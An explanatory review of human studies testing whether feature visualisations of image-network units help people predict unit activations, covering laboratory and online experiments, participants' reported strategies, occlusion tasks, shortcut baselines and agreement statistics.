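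*Don't trust your eyes* suggests why images optimised in this way might mislead people. It compared feature visualisations for the last layer of InceptionV1 with natural images and found that the network processes the two along very different paths for most of its depth. A synthetic image that strongly activates a unit through a path photographs don't take may not look like anything that activates the unit in a photograph. This may explain the result of Experiment I, but that experiment tested units in earlier layers.

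Borowski and colleagues tested only the 2017 method of feature visualisation and leave open whether others would do better. Newer methods do seem to produce clearer images. *VITAL* (2025) aims to make synthetic images more like natural ones. In its study, 58 participants judged how well the visualisations for a unit reflected photographs that activate it strongly. The new images did better than those of MACO, which the paper considers the best previous method for units inside a network, and also did better in a choice task modelled on earlier experiments. These comparisons were with other synthetic images, so they don't show whether the new images would help people as much as photographs do.

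### The same test online

Because ten specialists in a darkened chamber are a small and unusual sample, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, as they report in the appendix to their 2021 paper. They used the nine units from the 3 × 3 branch, one per module. Each worker saw only photographs or only synthetic images, and did nine main trials after one worked example and two practice trials. The researchers reused the laboratory trials, giving each laboratory participant's set to 13 workers per condition. They chose this number to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original.

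| Experiment | Right with photographs | Right with synthetic images | Answers known, photographs | Answers known, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 45 units | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% | 84% | 64% |
| Online, 9 units | 84 ± 3% | 65 ± 3% | 68% | 30% |

The last two columns use the formula from the first section, $s+(1-s)/2$, to correct for guessing. By this measure, online workers had a reliable basis for their choice on fewer than a third of the trials with synthetic images.

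The gap between the two conditions is about twice as large online as in the laboratory in percentage points. Zimmermann and colleagues found it only about a third larger in odds (the number of right answers for each wrong one). Odds are probably the fairer measure, because laboratory scores were so close to 100% that the gap in percentage points had little room to grow.

With synthetic images, workers were faster and seemed more confident than the laboratory participants, but they were right less often. With photographs, they took about as long. They earned a fixed $1.25 for the session, so they had little reason to spend extra time on confusing pictures. A session of nine trials also gave them less opportunity to get used to synthetic images, which most had probably never seen before.

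The replication shows that the advantage of photographs doesn't depend on expertise or laboratory conditions. It can't show that the result holds for other networks, because it comes from largely the same team and reuses the same network, units and photographs. Scores for synthetic images seem less stable than those for photographs. In a second laboratory experiment that included lay participants and more units, people were right 91% of the time with photographs, almost exactly as before, but only 72% with synthetic images.

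## What participants said about their strategies and how these changed

After the last trial, Borowski and colleagues interviewed the ten experts in Experiment I and the 13 lay participants in Experiment II, a second laboratory experiment. They asked what strategy people had used and whether it had changed during the experiment. They didn't ask the other ten participants in Experiment II, who were experts, about their strategies.

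### The cues people named

The interviewees described a wide variety of strategies. They often mentioned colours, edges, repeated patterns, the orientation of lines, small local structures and small objects. Borowski and colleagues don't report how many people named each cue or which cues people used for which units.

Most of these cues are simple visual properties, whereas the workers who named units for Zhou and colleagues often typed the names of objects, at least for the later layers. This may be partly because the two groups were asked different questions. People naming a unit's feature look for a word that covers all of its images, such as "wasp", while people choosing between a hornet and a foggy harbour only need a property that separates the two, such as the colour yellow.

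People who name the same cue can also differ widely in how well they understand a unit. One person may use colour because the unit responds to yellow, while another may use it because the reference photographs for the feather unit have blue sky in them. Only the first has identified the feature, though both would usually choose correctly and tell an interviewer that they had looked at colours.

Participants said some trials were easy and others hard, which fits the large differences between units in Experiment I. They found some synthetic images intuitive, but others didn't match any concept they could make sense of. A few participants called the synthetic images exhausting, and four said their first "gut feeling" about these images was more reliable.

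They may well be right. Nine synthetic images contain many details, some of them irrelevant by-products of the diversity term, and studying the images longer gives people more chances to settle on a meaningless detail. But reaction times can't confirm this. People answer easy trials quickly and correctly, so fast answers would tend to be more accurate even if extra thought always helped. A proper test would impose a time limit on a random half of the trials and compare people's accuracy with and without the limit.

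### Choosing by exclusion

Only three participants stressed that the minimally activating images were important to their decisions, but others may have used these images without thinking to mention them in an interview.

A few participants also described a strategy that Borowski and colleagues call the exclusion criterion. The participant looks for the query image that resembles the minimally activating references, rules it out and chooses the other one. In the invented trial from the first section, the foggy harbour looks a lot like the snowfield and the grey sea on the left of the screen. A participant who notices this can choose the hornet without looking at the wasps.

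Exclusion works because exactly one of the two query images comes from each end of the ranking. It gives people a second way to get the answer, and a small calculation shows how much this can be worth. Suppose a person recognises the strongly activating query image with probability $p$ and, independently, the minimally activating one with probability $q$, and guesses when both fail. The expected accuracy is then

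$$1-\frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{2}$$

If $p=0.5$ and the person doesn't use exclusion ($q=0$), they get 75% right. If exclusion also works half the time ($q=0.5$), accuracy rises to 87.5%, although the person's understanding of what activates the unit has not changed.

Choosing one image by ruling out the other is of little use outside the test. Someone who wants to know whether a unit will respond to one new photograph has no second image to rule out. Knowing that the photograph doesn't look like a snowfield or a white plate barely helps them predict the response, because most photographs don't look like either.

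Minimally activating images can also help people understand what a unit responds to. For the unit in module 3a, comparing them with the maximally activating images pointed to the direction of the stripes. Participants who called the minimally activating images important could have meant this kind of comparison, exclusion or both.

### Four ways of showing the references

The remarks about exclusion were one reason for Experiment II, in which Borowski and colleagues varied how many reference images people saw and whether these included minimally activating ones. They tested 80 randomly chosen units from five of the nine Inception modules, divided into four sets of 20, one of which they had already used in Experiment I. Each participant did 20 main trials with each combination of display and type of reference image, for a total of 160. The sets of units rotated between displays from one participant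 to the next, so that no display always had the easier units. The order of the displays also varied. Participants were attentive, missing only 13 of 736 catch trials.

| Strongly activating references | Minimally activating references | Right with photographs | Right with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 73% | 64% |
| 1 | 1 | Chart only | Chart only |
| 9 | None | Chart only | Chart only |
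| 9 | 9 | 91% | 72% |

Borowski and colleagues give numbers for the smallest and largest displays and show results for the other two only in a chart. For a single synthetic image, they report 65% in the abstract and 64% in the main text, a difference too small to matter.

After a correction for guessing, people had a reliable basis for their choice on 46% of trials when they saw a single photograph, but on only 28% when they saw a single synthetic image. Publications on feature visualisation often present a unit with just one synthetic image, the condition in which people did worse.

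The largest display raised the corrected figures to 82% with photographs and 44% with synthetic images. The odds increased almost fourfold with photographs but less than 1.5-fold with synthetic images, so the additional images helped much more when they were photographs.

Exclusion may be part of the reason, because the minimally activating query image is a photograph and is probably easier to match with nine other photographs than with nine synthetic images. The diversity term may also have contributed. The researchers used it only to generate several synthetic images for a unit, so participants who saw nine images instead of one also saw any unrelated details it added.

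The two displays with printed figures differ in the number of images and in whether they include minimally activating ones, so comparing them can't show how much each change affected accuracy. The researchers report that both changes tended to improve accuracy, especially with photographs, although not every comparison was statistically significant. This supports the participants who said the minimally activating images mattered.

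It doesn't show that people used the minimally activating images for exclusion, because every display in Experiment II also contained at least one strongly activating image. A display with nine minimally activating images and nothing else would be a better test, because people would know only what the unit doesn't respond to and would have to choose by exclusion. If they still got close to 91% right with photographs, a high score in the standard task would be much weaker evidence that people know what activates a unit.

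### Experts did no better than lay participants

Borowski and colleagues expected experts to do better than lay people in Experiment II, but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). The advantage of photographs over synthetic images was about the same in both groups (p = 0.53 for the difference).

The comparison was reasonably fair, since experts and lay participants saw the same images and only the explanation of the task was simpler for the lay participants. But with only 10 experts and 13 lay participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

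The researchers also compared experts by their familiarity with feature visualisation. Some knew convolutional networks but not the method, some had heard or read about it, and some had used it. With synthetic images, accuracy fell with expertise in Experiment I and rose with it in Experiment II. Some of these subgroups contained only one person, so the opposite trends are more likely to be noise than a real effect. The researchers had thought that computational neuroscientists might do better, because many of them know similar synthetic images from research on monkey and rodent brains. In Experiment I, the neuroscientists scored about the same as the specialists in computer vision and machine learning.

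The cues participants described in the interviews may explain why expertise made so little difference. Anyone with normal sight can compare colours, line directions and small objects, and knowing how a filter works doesn't obviously help with that. That knowledge might help more if people had to predict a unit's response to an unusual image, or explain why two similar images activate the unit differently.

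### Whether people really changed their strategies

Most interviewees said they adapted their strategy during the experiment. Lay participants in particular said the feedback after each trial was helpful and taught them new strategies. This is plausible, although the feedback on one trial usually came too late to help with the same unit, so it could mainly improve a participant's general approach.

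Some changes in strategy may have had little to do with learning, because the task itself changed. In both experiments, participants switched between blocks of photographs and blocks of synthetic images, and in Experiment II they also switched between the four displays. A participant who had been choosing by exclusion had to stop when the display no longer included minimally activating images, and could then accurately report that their strategy had changed.

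Lay participants' emphasis on feedback is also hard to interpret. All the lay interviewees came from Experiment II and all the expert interviewees from Experiment I, so differences in what they said could be due to the experiment rather than their background. Everyone received feedback after every trial, so there was no group without feedback to compare accuracy with.

The most direct evidence of learning would be a rise in accuracy over a session. Borowski and colleagues make two less direct comparisons between earlier and later answers, and neither provides much evidence of learning.

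The first comes from the end of Experiment I, when each participant repeated 18 earlier trials. Six had photographs as references, six had synthetic images and six had no references. In describing the method, the researchers say they picked these trials at random. In the results section, they say more specifically that they took the three trials with the highest and the three with the lowest confidence ratings in each condition.

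Participants mostly repeated their answers when they had reference images, and did so less often when they had none. Their accuracy rose most without references, rose a little with photographs, and fell slightly with synthetic images.

Accuracy rose most on the trials without references, which is hard to explain by people learning to use the references better. Memory is a simpler explanation, because participants had already seen the correct answer to each of these trials, and many said they remembered them. They had originally done little better than chance without references, so they had many wrong answers to correct. Correcting an answer also means giving a different one the second time, which would explain why people were less consistent in this condition.

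Memory should have helped with the synthetic images too, but accuracy on those went down. However, ten people repeating six trials each gave only 60 answers per condition, so a single answer changes accuracy by almost two percentage points and a slight rise or fall doesn't mean much.

Participants in Experiment II also rated how intuitive the synthetic images were for the same three units before and after the main trials, on a scale from −100 (not intuitive) to +100 (intuitive). The average rating rose slightly, but the increase was statistically significant for only one unit, in module 4b (p < 0.001).

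The main trials used other units, so participants learned nothing new about these three in between. They may have become more used to synthetic images in general, or found the same screen less strange the second time. People can also come to find images more intuitive without changing how they choose between photographs. The ratings are therefore consistent with a change of strategy but are poor evidence for one.

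### How well people know why they chose

The interviews can be only as accurate as people's knowledge of their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed many psychological experiments in *Telling More Than We Can Know* and concluded that this knowledge is often poor.

In one of these experiments, people who were afraid of snakes looked at pictures of snakes and at slides with the word "shock", which came with an electric shock, while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up for the shock slides but never for the snakes. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but believed they were just noise. Yet the two groups didn't differ in how afraid of snakes they said they were.

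Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who explain a choice are usually judging which causes would be plausible, not recalling what went on in their minds. Their explanations tend to be correct when the real cause is easy to notice and a plausible reason for the choice.

Colours, patterns and small objects meet both conditions, so participants may well have described these cues accurately. But on this view, someone who had never done the task could have produced much the same list by thinking about how to match photographs. The reports of exclusion are more informative because that strategy is less obvious.

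Participants are less likely to have reported influences that are hard to notice or that seem like bad reasons. For example, they may have favoured a sharper photograph or one with a clearer main object. Participants scored near chance without reference images, so such preferences alone don't produce many right answers. But they could still influence a choice when the references are unclear, perhaps without the participant noticing.

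People can also be wrong about whether they have changed. In an experiment by Bem and McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, participants wrote essays against their own opinions, believing that they had freely chosen to do so. Their opinions moved towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions, while a control group remembered their earlier opinions accurately.

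Some of the laboratory participants who reported no change of strategy may therefore have changed strategy without noticing. Others may have reported a change that did not happen, because they assumed they must have learned something from feedback on more than a hundred trials.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to the guessing task, because many of the experiments in the review concern attitudes, fear and pain. Nisbett and Wilson are even more pessimistic about perception. They consider it well established that people have almost no awareness of perceptual processes, and they note that people usually can't answer when asked about them. The laboratory participants could readily name their cues, so they probably did at least part of the task by deliberate comparison. Four of them trusted a "gut feeling", which sounds more like perception. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, those four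 could say very little about where it came from.

Other psychologists objected to such a broad conclusion. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, treats Nisbett and Wilson's debate with Ericsson and Simon as typical of how polarised views of introspection had become. Ericsson and Simon held that people's reports can be good evidence if they describe what they are paying attention to while they work, or very soon afterwards. They put less trust in answers to later questions about reasons or general methods.

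Critics also complained that the 1977 review never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. A reanalysis of a related experiment found clear signs that people had some access to their reasons. The critics recommended studying when people can report their reasons accurately, instead of arguing about whether they ever can.

The laboratory interviews are weak evidence by Ericsson and Simon's standard. Experts completed 135 main trials and lay participants 160, with different units and different kinds of reference images, before summing up their strategies in a conversation. They could easily have forgotten a rule they used for only a few units, or described the rule from the last few trials as if they had followed it throughout. Researchers could instead stop people after randomly selected trials and ask which details decided their choice, or have them think aloud,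 though talking might change how they choose.

The interviews were more useful as a source of ideas. The remarks about exclusion led to an experiment on minimally activating images, and its results didn't depend on participants' accounts of their own thinking. Researchers could similarly check the reported cues by seeing whether people who say they go by colour pick the lemon over the zebra in the example from the first section.

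Nisbett and Wilson looked for comparisons of this kind between what people said and what they did. They got five correlations, all close to zero. Two were in published studies, and researchers who had run three other studies sent them the rest.

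## Guessing the effect of covering part of an image

When the two query images are different photographs, a participant can choose correctly by matching details unrelated to the unit, such as the beaks and blue sky in the feather unit's photographs. In their 2021 experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues removed most of these differences by making both query images from the same photograph. They covered a different part of it in each copy and asked people which copy activated the unit more.

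### Two copies of one photograph

The photograph is one of the 20 that activate the unit most strongly out of about 600,000. A program places a square patch on it and tries every possible position. The patch has the average colour of the pixels it hides, and its sides are 40% as long as the photograph's, so it covers about 16% of the area. If $m_p(x)$ is the photograph $x$ with the patch at position $p$, the program selects the two positions

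$$p_{\text{low}}=\arg\min_p\, a_k(m_p(x)),\qquad p_{\text{high}}=\arg\max_p\, a_k(m_p(x))$$

The right answer is the copy with the patch at $p_{\text{high}}$, because it activates the unit more. Suppose a photograph of a parrot gives the feather unit an activation of 8.0. A patch over the wing lowers this to 3.0, while a patch over the head lowers it only to 7.6. The participant sees the original photograph with the two copies below it, and should choose the one with the covered head. A participant who has noticed only that the reference images show birds has no reason to prefer either copy, and one who believes the unit responds to beaks will choose the wrong one.

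Zimmermann and colleagues reason that people who know what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict the effect of removing it. The two copies of the image differ only in what the patches hide, so that must cause the difference in activation. This makes the task a fairer test of the claim that synthetic images isolate the cause and so can show, for example, whether a unit responds to a dog's eye or to its whole face.

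The task still can't distinguish between features that occupy the same place. A patch over a wasp hides the yellow, the stripes and the insect at once, so a participant who is wrong about which of these the unit responds to will choose correctly anyway.

Covering part of a photograph also makes it slightly unnatural, so the network might treat it as something else entirely. To check this, the researchers compared the network's five most likely labels for each photograph with and without the patch, and found that the two sets overlapped for 97.8% of the images. This is reassuring about the network as a whole, but a unit in an early layer could still respond to the patch's straight edges without any effect on the labels. The researchers also found that the reference photographs seldom had the same ImageNet label as the query photograph, so naming the category would not have helped participants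 much.

### Five conditions

The experiment used 18 units of InceptionV1, one from the 3 × 3 branch and one from the pooling branch of each of the nine modules. All had appeared in Experiment I. Each unit had ten query photographs, which made 180 different trials. Each participant did 18 of these, one for each unit.

The researchers assigned 50 online participants to each of five conditions:

- Synthetic: nine feature visualisations.
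- Natural: nine strongly activating photographs.
- Mixed: five photographs and four feature visualisations.
- Blurred: the same nine photographs, with everything blurred except one square. The program chose the position of the square that kept the activation highest.
- None: no reference images.

No condition included minimally activating images, which some participants in the laboratory had used to rule out a query image. Participants got feedback only during practice. The two first authors, Zimmermann and Borowski, also did all 180 trials in every condition. Their results serve as an estimate of how well people can do if they fully understand the task and try hard.

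| Reference images | Online participants, right | Two experts, right | Online participants, time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% | 7.1 s |
| Natural | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% | 6.1 s |
| Mixed | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% | 7.8 s |
| Blurred | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% | 9.0 s |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% | 3.9 s |

The abstract in the conference proceedings gives 68% instead of 67% for synthetic images, which doesn't affect the conclusions. Only the condition without reference images differed significantly from the others.

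With the first section's correction for guessing, people had a reliable basis for their choice on about 34% of trials with reference images and 20% of trials without them. Reference images therefore helped a little, and the kind of image hardly mattered. In this task, photographs did not have the large advantage over synthetic images that the same group had found in Experiment I and again in its online replication.

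This fits the suspicion that photographs had done so well partly because they offered more incidental details to match. Those details help little when both query images show the same parrot. But the task is also much harder, and the online participants' averages all lie between 60% and 67%, so a real difference between the two kinds of images could be hard to see. The experts did score four points higher with photographs than with synthetic images, but there were only two of them and the margins of error overlap.

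The blurred photographs gave the most surprising result. They show which part of each reference image matters, yet people took longest with them and did no better. Perhaps participants could already tell what the reference images had in common but had trouble working out which patch hid more of it. Or the clear square, which is as large as the patch, may still have contained too many candidate features to help much.

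Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores. The experts, who had designed the task, scored only one to six points higher than the online participants. People also took several seconds per trial, and longer when they had reference images to study.

### Four shortcuts that need no reference images

People without reference images got 60% right in this task, compared with close to chance in Experiment I, so the query images themselves must contain some clue. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated four simple rules that a participant might follow without knowing anything about the unit.

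The simplest rule is to choose the copy whose patch lies further from the centre. A participant who assumes that units respond to objects could use it, because photographers tend to put important things in the middle. The program applied this rule to every trial and got 49% right, no better than guessing.

The main object isn't always in the middle. To test the second shortcut, keeping the main object visible, three of the authors judged in every trial which patch hid more of the most prominent object. Following the shortcut meant choosing the other copy. In 58 of the 180 trials, there was no clear answer, either because at least two of the three had very low confidence or because one did and the other two disagreed. Many of these photographs had no single main object. The researchers filled the gaps with random choices and calculated the expected score for each person's judgements. These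 scores averaged 63 ± 1%.

This figure probably understates the rule's accuracy. When the researchers instead took a majority vote of the three judgements, the expected accuracy rose to 70 ± 2%, higher than the average for online participants in any condition. If the rule was right on about half of the 58 unclear trials, it was right on about 80% of the rest. The researchers preferred the lower figure because they also score participants individually before averaging, so it allows a fair comparison with a typical person. The higher figure better indicates how much of the task can be solved by looking for the main object.

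The third shortcut is to choose the copy whose patch covers the less varied region. A patch over plain blue sky removes little information, so it seems unlikely to affect the unit much. The program measured the standard deviation of the pixels under each patch and chose the copy with the lower value. This also gave 63%, without human judgement.

The last shortcut, the saliency shortcut, is to choose the copy whose patch covers the region people look at less. To predict where people would look, the researchers used DeepGaze IIE, a model that produces a map of probabilities from the uncovered photograph. The program added up the probabilities under each patch and chose the copy with the lower total, which was right 61% of the time. This shortcut relies slightly more on what networks learn than the other three do, because an earlier version of the model, described in *DeepGaze II* (2016), makes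 its predictions from the features of a network trained to recognise objects. Those features may be similar to InceptionV1's, in which case the model could do well here even if human attention had little to do with the units.

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the reference images add little, since participants who saw them did only about four points better than the best shortcuts. The comparison with participants who saw no references is more direct evidence, because both groups were people doing the same task. The shortcuts explain how participants without references could get 60% right.

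Shortcuts can help people far more with other units. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) describes a pilot study with 42 people that placed the patches in the same way but used units from the output layer, which stand for whole classes such as "peacock" or "broccoli". People without reference images got 83% right. The patch that left the activation highest often covered the background, which made the answer obvious. For the main study, the researchers moved this patch to a different object or to another part of the same one. The problem was probably milder in the 2021 study because it used units inside the network, which often respond to a texture or a small part instead of the main object.

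### Measuring whether two people choose alike

Two people can both get 67% right without agreeing on which trials. To find out whether people used similar strategies, Zimmermann and colleagues compared their answers trial by trial with a statistic called Cohen's kappa. It measures how much more often two people agree than they would by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}$$

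Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of trials on which they agree, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if they chose independently. Suppose two participants pick the same image on 13 of 18 trials, so $p_{\text{obs}}=0.72$. If each picks the left-hand image half the time, both will pick it on a quarter of trials by chance, and both will pick the other one on another quarter, so $p_{\text{exp}}=0.5$. Then

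$$\kappa=\frac{0.72-0.5}{1-0.5}=0.44$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and negative values mean the two people tend to choose differently. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain the values in between in terms of copying. For two equally accurate decision makers, we would expect a kappa of 0.44 if one copied 44% of the other's answers and chose independently on the rest.

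A kappa from 18 trials is very noisy. In the worked example, one more agreement would raise it by 0.11. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per decision maker. The 2021 experiment partly makes up for this by averaging over many pairs of people. In each condition, five people saw each of the ten sets of photographs, which gives ten pairs per set and 100 pairs per condition, so the averages are much more reliable than any single kappa.

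Two people can also agree because both are accurate. If each independently has a 67% chance of being right on every trial, they will choose the same image on $0.67^2+0.33^2=56\%$ of trials. With a chance level of 50%, that alone gives a kappa of 0.12. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, account for this by calculating the expected agreement from the two accuracies, so that only agreement above 56% counts. In the worked example, this would lower kappa from 0.44 to 0.37. Zimmermann and colleagues describe their kappa as correcting for the agreement expected by chance, which could refer to either calculation.

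### How far people agreed with each other and with the shortcuts

The table shows the average kappa between two participants in the same condition, and between participants and three of the shortcuts. The main-object shortcut has no values because it had no clear answer on about a third of the trials.

| Reference images | Another participant | Centre visible | Less varied region covered | Less looked-at region covered |
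|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Natural | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Blurred | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| None | 0.28 | −0.04 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

All the values are 0.40 or lower, so people had something in common but often made different choices. Of the shortcuts, they agreed most with the saliency shortcut in every condition, and hardly at all with the centre shortcut. Participants with photographs agreed slightly more with the saliency shortcut than with each other. This can happen because the shortcut follows a fixed rule while each person adds some random choices, so two people who both follow the rule loosely will agree less with each other than with the rule.

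People who saw synthetic references agreed least with each other. Their kappa was 0.14, barely above the 0.12 that accuracy alone would produce if the chance level were 50%. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people are more familiar with natural images and therefore pick up the same information from them. The diversity term may also contribute, because different people may focus on different stray details.

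Without reference images, people had only the query photograph to go by, yet their agreement (a kappa of 0.28) was twice as high as with synthetic references. They seem to have shared some idea of which part of a photograph is important. Synthetic references apparently drew people away from this idea in different directions, but accuracy was still seven points higher than without references. Agreement between people is therefore a poor measure of how much they know about a unit.

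### What agreement with a shortcut can show

Participants didn't necessarily make their choices by looking for the copy in which the most eye-catching part remained visible. Similar answers are necessary for a shared strategy but don't prove that there is one, because decision makers can produce the same answers in different ways. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two computer programs that sort a list by different methods and always give the same result.

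The saliency shortcut is right on 61% of trials in this experiment, so a participant who knew exactly what the unit responds to and always answered correctly would still agree with the shortcut on 61% of trials. With chance at 50%, that gives a kappa of 0.22. Low agreement is easier to interpret. The kappa values for the centre shortcut are close to zero, so few participants can have followed it consistently.

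The most informative trials are the ones on which the saliency shortcut gives the wrong answer. Someone who knows the feature should still do well there, while someone who follows the shortcut should do badly. The published averages allow a rough estimate of how participants did. Let $A$ be their accuracy, $S$ the shortcut's accuracy and $c$ the share of trials on which the two agree. The share of all trials on which the participant is right and the shortcut wrong is then

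$$\frac{1+A-S-c}{2}$$

With photographs, participants were right on 67% of trials ($A=0.67$) and the shortcut was right on 61% ($S=0.61$). A kappa of 0.40 at a chance level of 50% means that participants agreed with the shortcut on 70% of trials ($c=0.70$). The formula then gives 0.18 as the share of all trials on which participants were right and the shortcut was wrong. Since the shortcut was wrong on 39% of trials, participants were right on about 46% of the trials it got wrong.

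| Reference images | Right when the shortcut is right | Right when the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 42% |
| Natural | 80% | 46% |
| Synthetic | 75% | 54% |

Using accuracy-based chance levels changes these estimates by no more than about four points. By these estimates, photographs helped people mostly on trials where the eye-catching part of the image was also the important one. When it wasn't, people with photographs still did no better than random guessing. Synthetic images seem to have helped more on those trials, as they should if they show the cause without its usual surroundings.

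The difference is weak evidence, though. The margins of error in the published figures add up to at least six points either way for each estimate in the right-hand column. The trials on which the shortcut fails may also be harder for other reasons, such as an unclear feature. The data are public, so anyone could count these trials directly instead of estimating from averages.

A stronger test would deliberately use photographs in which the feature lies in a dull corner and the main object is irrelevant to the unit, so that all four shortcuts lead to the wrong copy. Accuracy well above 50% on such trials would be hard to explain unless participants knew something about the feature.

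### Easy units, hard units and the size of the patch

Accuracy differed more between units than between kinds of reference image. For most units it was close to chance or only slightly above, but a few had high scores. One easy unit, in the pooling branch of module 5a, seems to respond to yellow and black together, and both colours are clearly visible in the reference and query images. For a unit in the pooling branch of module 3b, it is hard to tell from any of the images what the feature is. People scored clearly below the 50% expected from guessing on this unit, so something must have drawn them to the wrong copy. A shortcut could have done this if the unit responds to the background.

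Scores also varied between photographs for the same unit. Some of this variation is noise, because each photograph received only five answers per condition, but the patches also matter more in some photographs than in others. Zimmermann and colleagues measured this by dividing the difference in activation between the two copies by the activation of the uncovered photograph. For the parrot, this is $(7.6-3.0)/8.0=0.58$. Accuracy tended to be higher when this relative difference was larger, more clearly in the pooling branch than in the 3 × 3 branch.

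Activations should differ only slightly between copies when the feature is spread over the whole photograph. A unit's activation is an average over all positions, so if stripes fill the picture, a patch removes about the same amount of them wherever it lies. One copy will still have a slightly higher activation and count as the right answer, but knowing that the unit responds to stripes doesn't help anyone find it. Even a person with perfect knowledge of every unit would therefore score below 100%. Nobody knows how far below, so it is hard to say whether a gain of seven points from reference images is a small or fairly large part of what was possible.

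The fixed size of the patch also makes it hard to cover only a small feature that drives the unit, a limitation Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge. A square 40% as wide as the photograph will often hide a dog's eye together with much of its face. Someone who thinks the unit responds to eyes would then make the same choice as someone who thinks it responds to faces. Synthetic images are supposed to help people tell such features apart, so the experiment could have missed this advantage. The two patches may even overlap and hide some of the same things.

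The researchers suggest more complex changes to the images as a next step. Patches shaped to fit single parts, such as an eye or an ear, would allow finer comparisons, but they would hide less of the photograph, so the activation would often change less and the right answer would be harder to see. Covering part of an image is still a popular choice, and the user study instructions in *VITAL* use it as the example of a change whose effect people should be able to predict.

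## Nine networks, harder images and a similarity rule that imitates people

All the choice experiments by Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues up to 2021 used units from a single network, InceptionV1. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues gave the two-choice task to online participants for nine networks. They wanted to know whether larger, newer and more accurate networks have units that people find easier to understand, and found that they do not. Their data also help show what people's accuracy in this task depends on.

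### Nine networks, one accuracy

The networks differ in size, design, training data and training method:

| Network | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Oldest and smallest, with 6.8 million adjustable numbers |
| ResNet-50 | Common reference point for the others |
| DenseNet-201 | Many more layers |
| WideResNet-50 | More units per layer |
| ConvNeXt-B | Recent convolutional design, the largest at 89 million |
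| ViT-B | Vision transformer |
| CLIP ResNet-50 and CLIP ViT-B | Trained on 400 million images from the web instead of about one million from ImageNet |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to pixels |

For each network, the researchers picked 84 units by first drawing a layer at random and then a unit within it. If they had drawn from all units at once, the later layers, which usually have more units, would have dominated the sample. Thirty people judged each unit, compared with ten in the first laboratory experiment, and nobody saw the same unit twice.

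The researchers asked participants which images fit together, so that people could do the task without knowing what a unit is. The instructions didn't hint at looking for colours or shapes, but they weren't entirely neutral about strategy, because a participant who simply looked for the best match was following them.

More than 1,900 people took part, and 76,000 of the 133,310 recorded trials passed the quality checks. These checks excluded people who failed the catch trials, rushed, took implausibly long, or chose the same screen position more than 90% of the time. Participants also had to get the practice trials right before they could start, so the results describe people who had already found some way to match images in easy, hand-picked examples.

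With photographs as references, these people were right on about 80% of trials for every network. After the correction for guessing described in the first section, this means they had a reliable basis for their choice on about 60% of trials. Zimmermann and colleagues show the average for each network only in a chart, but most differences between the networks were not statistically significant. People did slightly worse on the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on InceptionV1.

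People did worse with synthetic images than with photographs on all seven networks for which the researchers tried both. They didn't try synthetic images on the two vision transformers because there is no generally accepted way to compute feature visualisations for them. The synthetic images worked best for InceptionV1 and the robust ResNet-50. A robust network has fewer pixel patterns that raise a unit's activation without looking like anything, so the optimisation is more likely to end in a recognisable picture. The images may have worked well for InceptionV1 because researchers developed feature visualisation largely on that network. The 2023 team adjusted the number of optimisation steps and the weight of the diversity term for every unit, but kept the rest of the method.

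The study could easily have missed small differences between networks. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units so that they could detect a gap of about ten percentage points, which they considered the smallest that matters in practice. Units within the same network differed by far more than that.

The confidence ratings suggest that people could usually tell a good match from a poor one when the references were photographs, but mostly could not when they were synthetic images. With photographs, very confident answers were right more often than hesitant ones for almost every network. With synthetic images, this was true for two networks at most.

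### Query images from further down the ranking

In these trials, both the query images and the references came from the extremes of the ranking. For each unit, the researchers used the 180 most strongly activating photographs as candidate references and the next 20 as query images. ImageNet's training set has over a million photographs, so an image ranked 181 to 200 is still a near-perfect example of what the unit responds to.

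Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated the experiment for ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with less extreme query images. They took the strongly activating queries from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and apparently moved the weakly activating queries towards the middle by the same amount. They kept the reference images at the extremes.

Accuracy fell sharply at the first step, from the extremes to the 99th percentile, and kept falling as the query images became more ordinary. With synthetic references, the first step alone brought accuracy close to 50%. The researchers didn't test these references at the harder levels because accuracy had already been fairly low with extreme query images. They call the first step a small change, which is true in percentiles but not in ranks, since more than 10,000 photographs activate the unit more strongly than an image at the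 99th percentile.

This makes the task harder for participants who match images by subject. ImageNet's photographs fall into 1,000 categories of roughly equal size, so the top 200 photographs for a unit can all come from one category, but the top 1% must come from at least ten. Suppose the invented unit from the first section responds to yellow and black stripes. Its references all show wasps, hornets and bees, and so do the query images at rank 190. At the 99th percentile, the query image might be a strip of barrier tape or a taxi with a chequered band. A participant looking for insects would then have no basis for choosing, but one who noticed the stripes could still choose correctly.

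Many participants had probably been matching something that only the extreme examples share. Their high accuracy in the easy version shows that they could recognise another extreme example, but not that they could tell which of two ordinary photographs activates the unit more. Someone who wants to understand the network needs to be able to do both.

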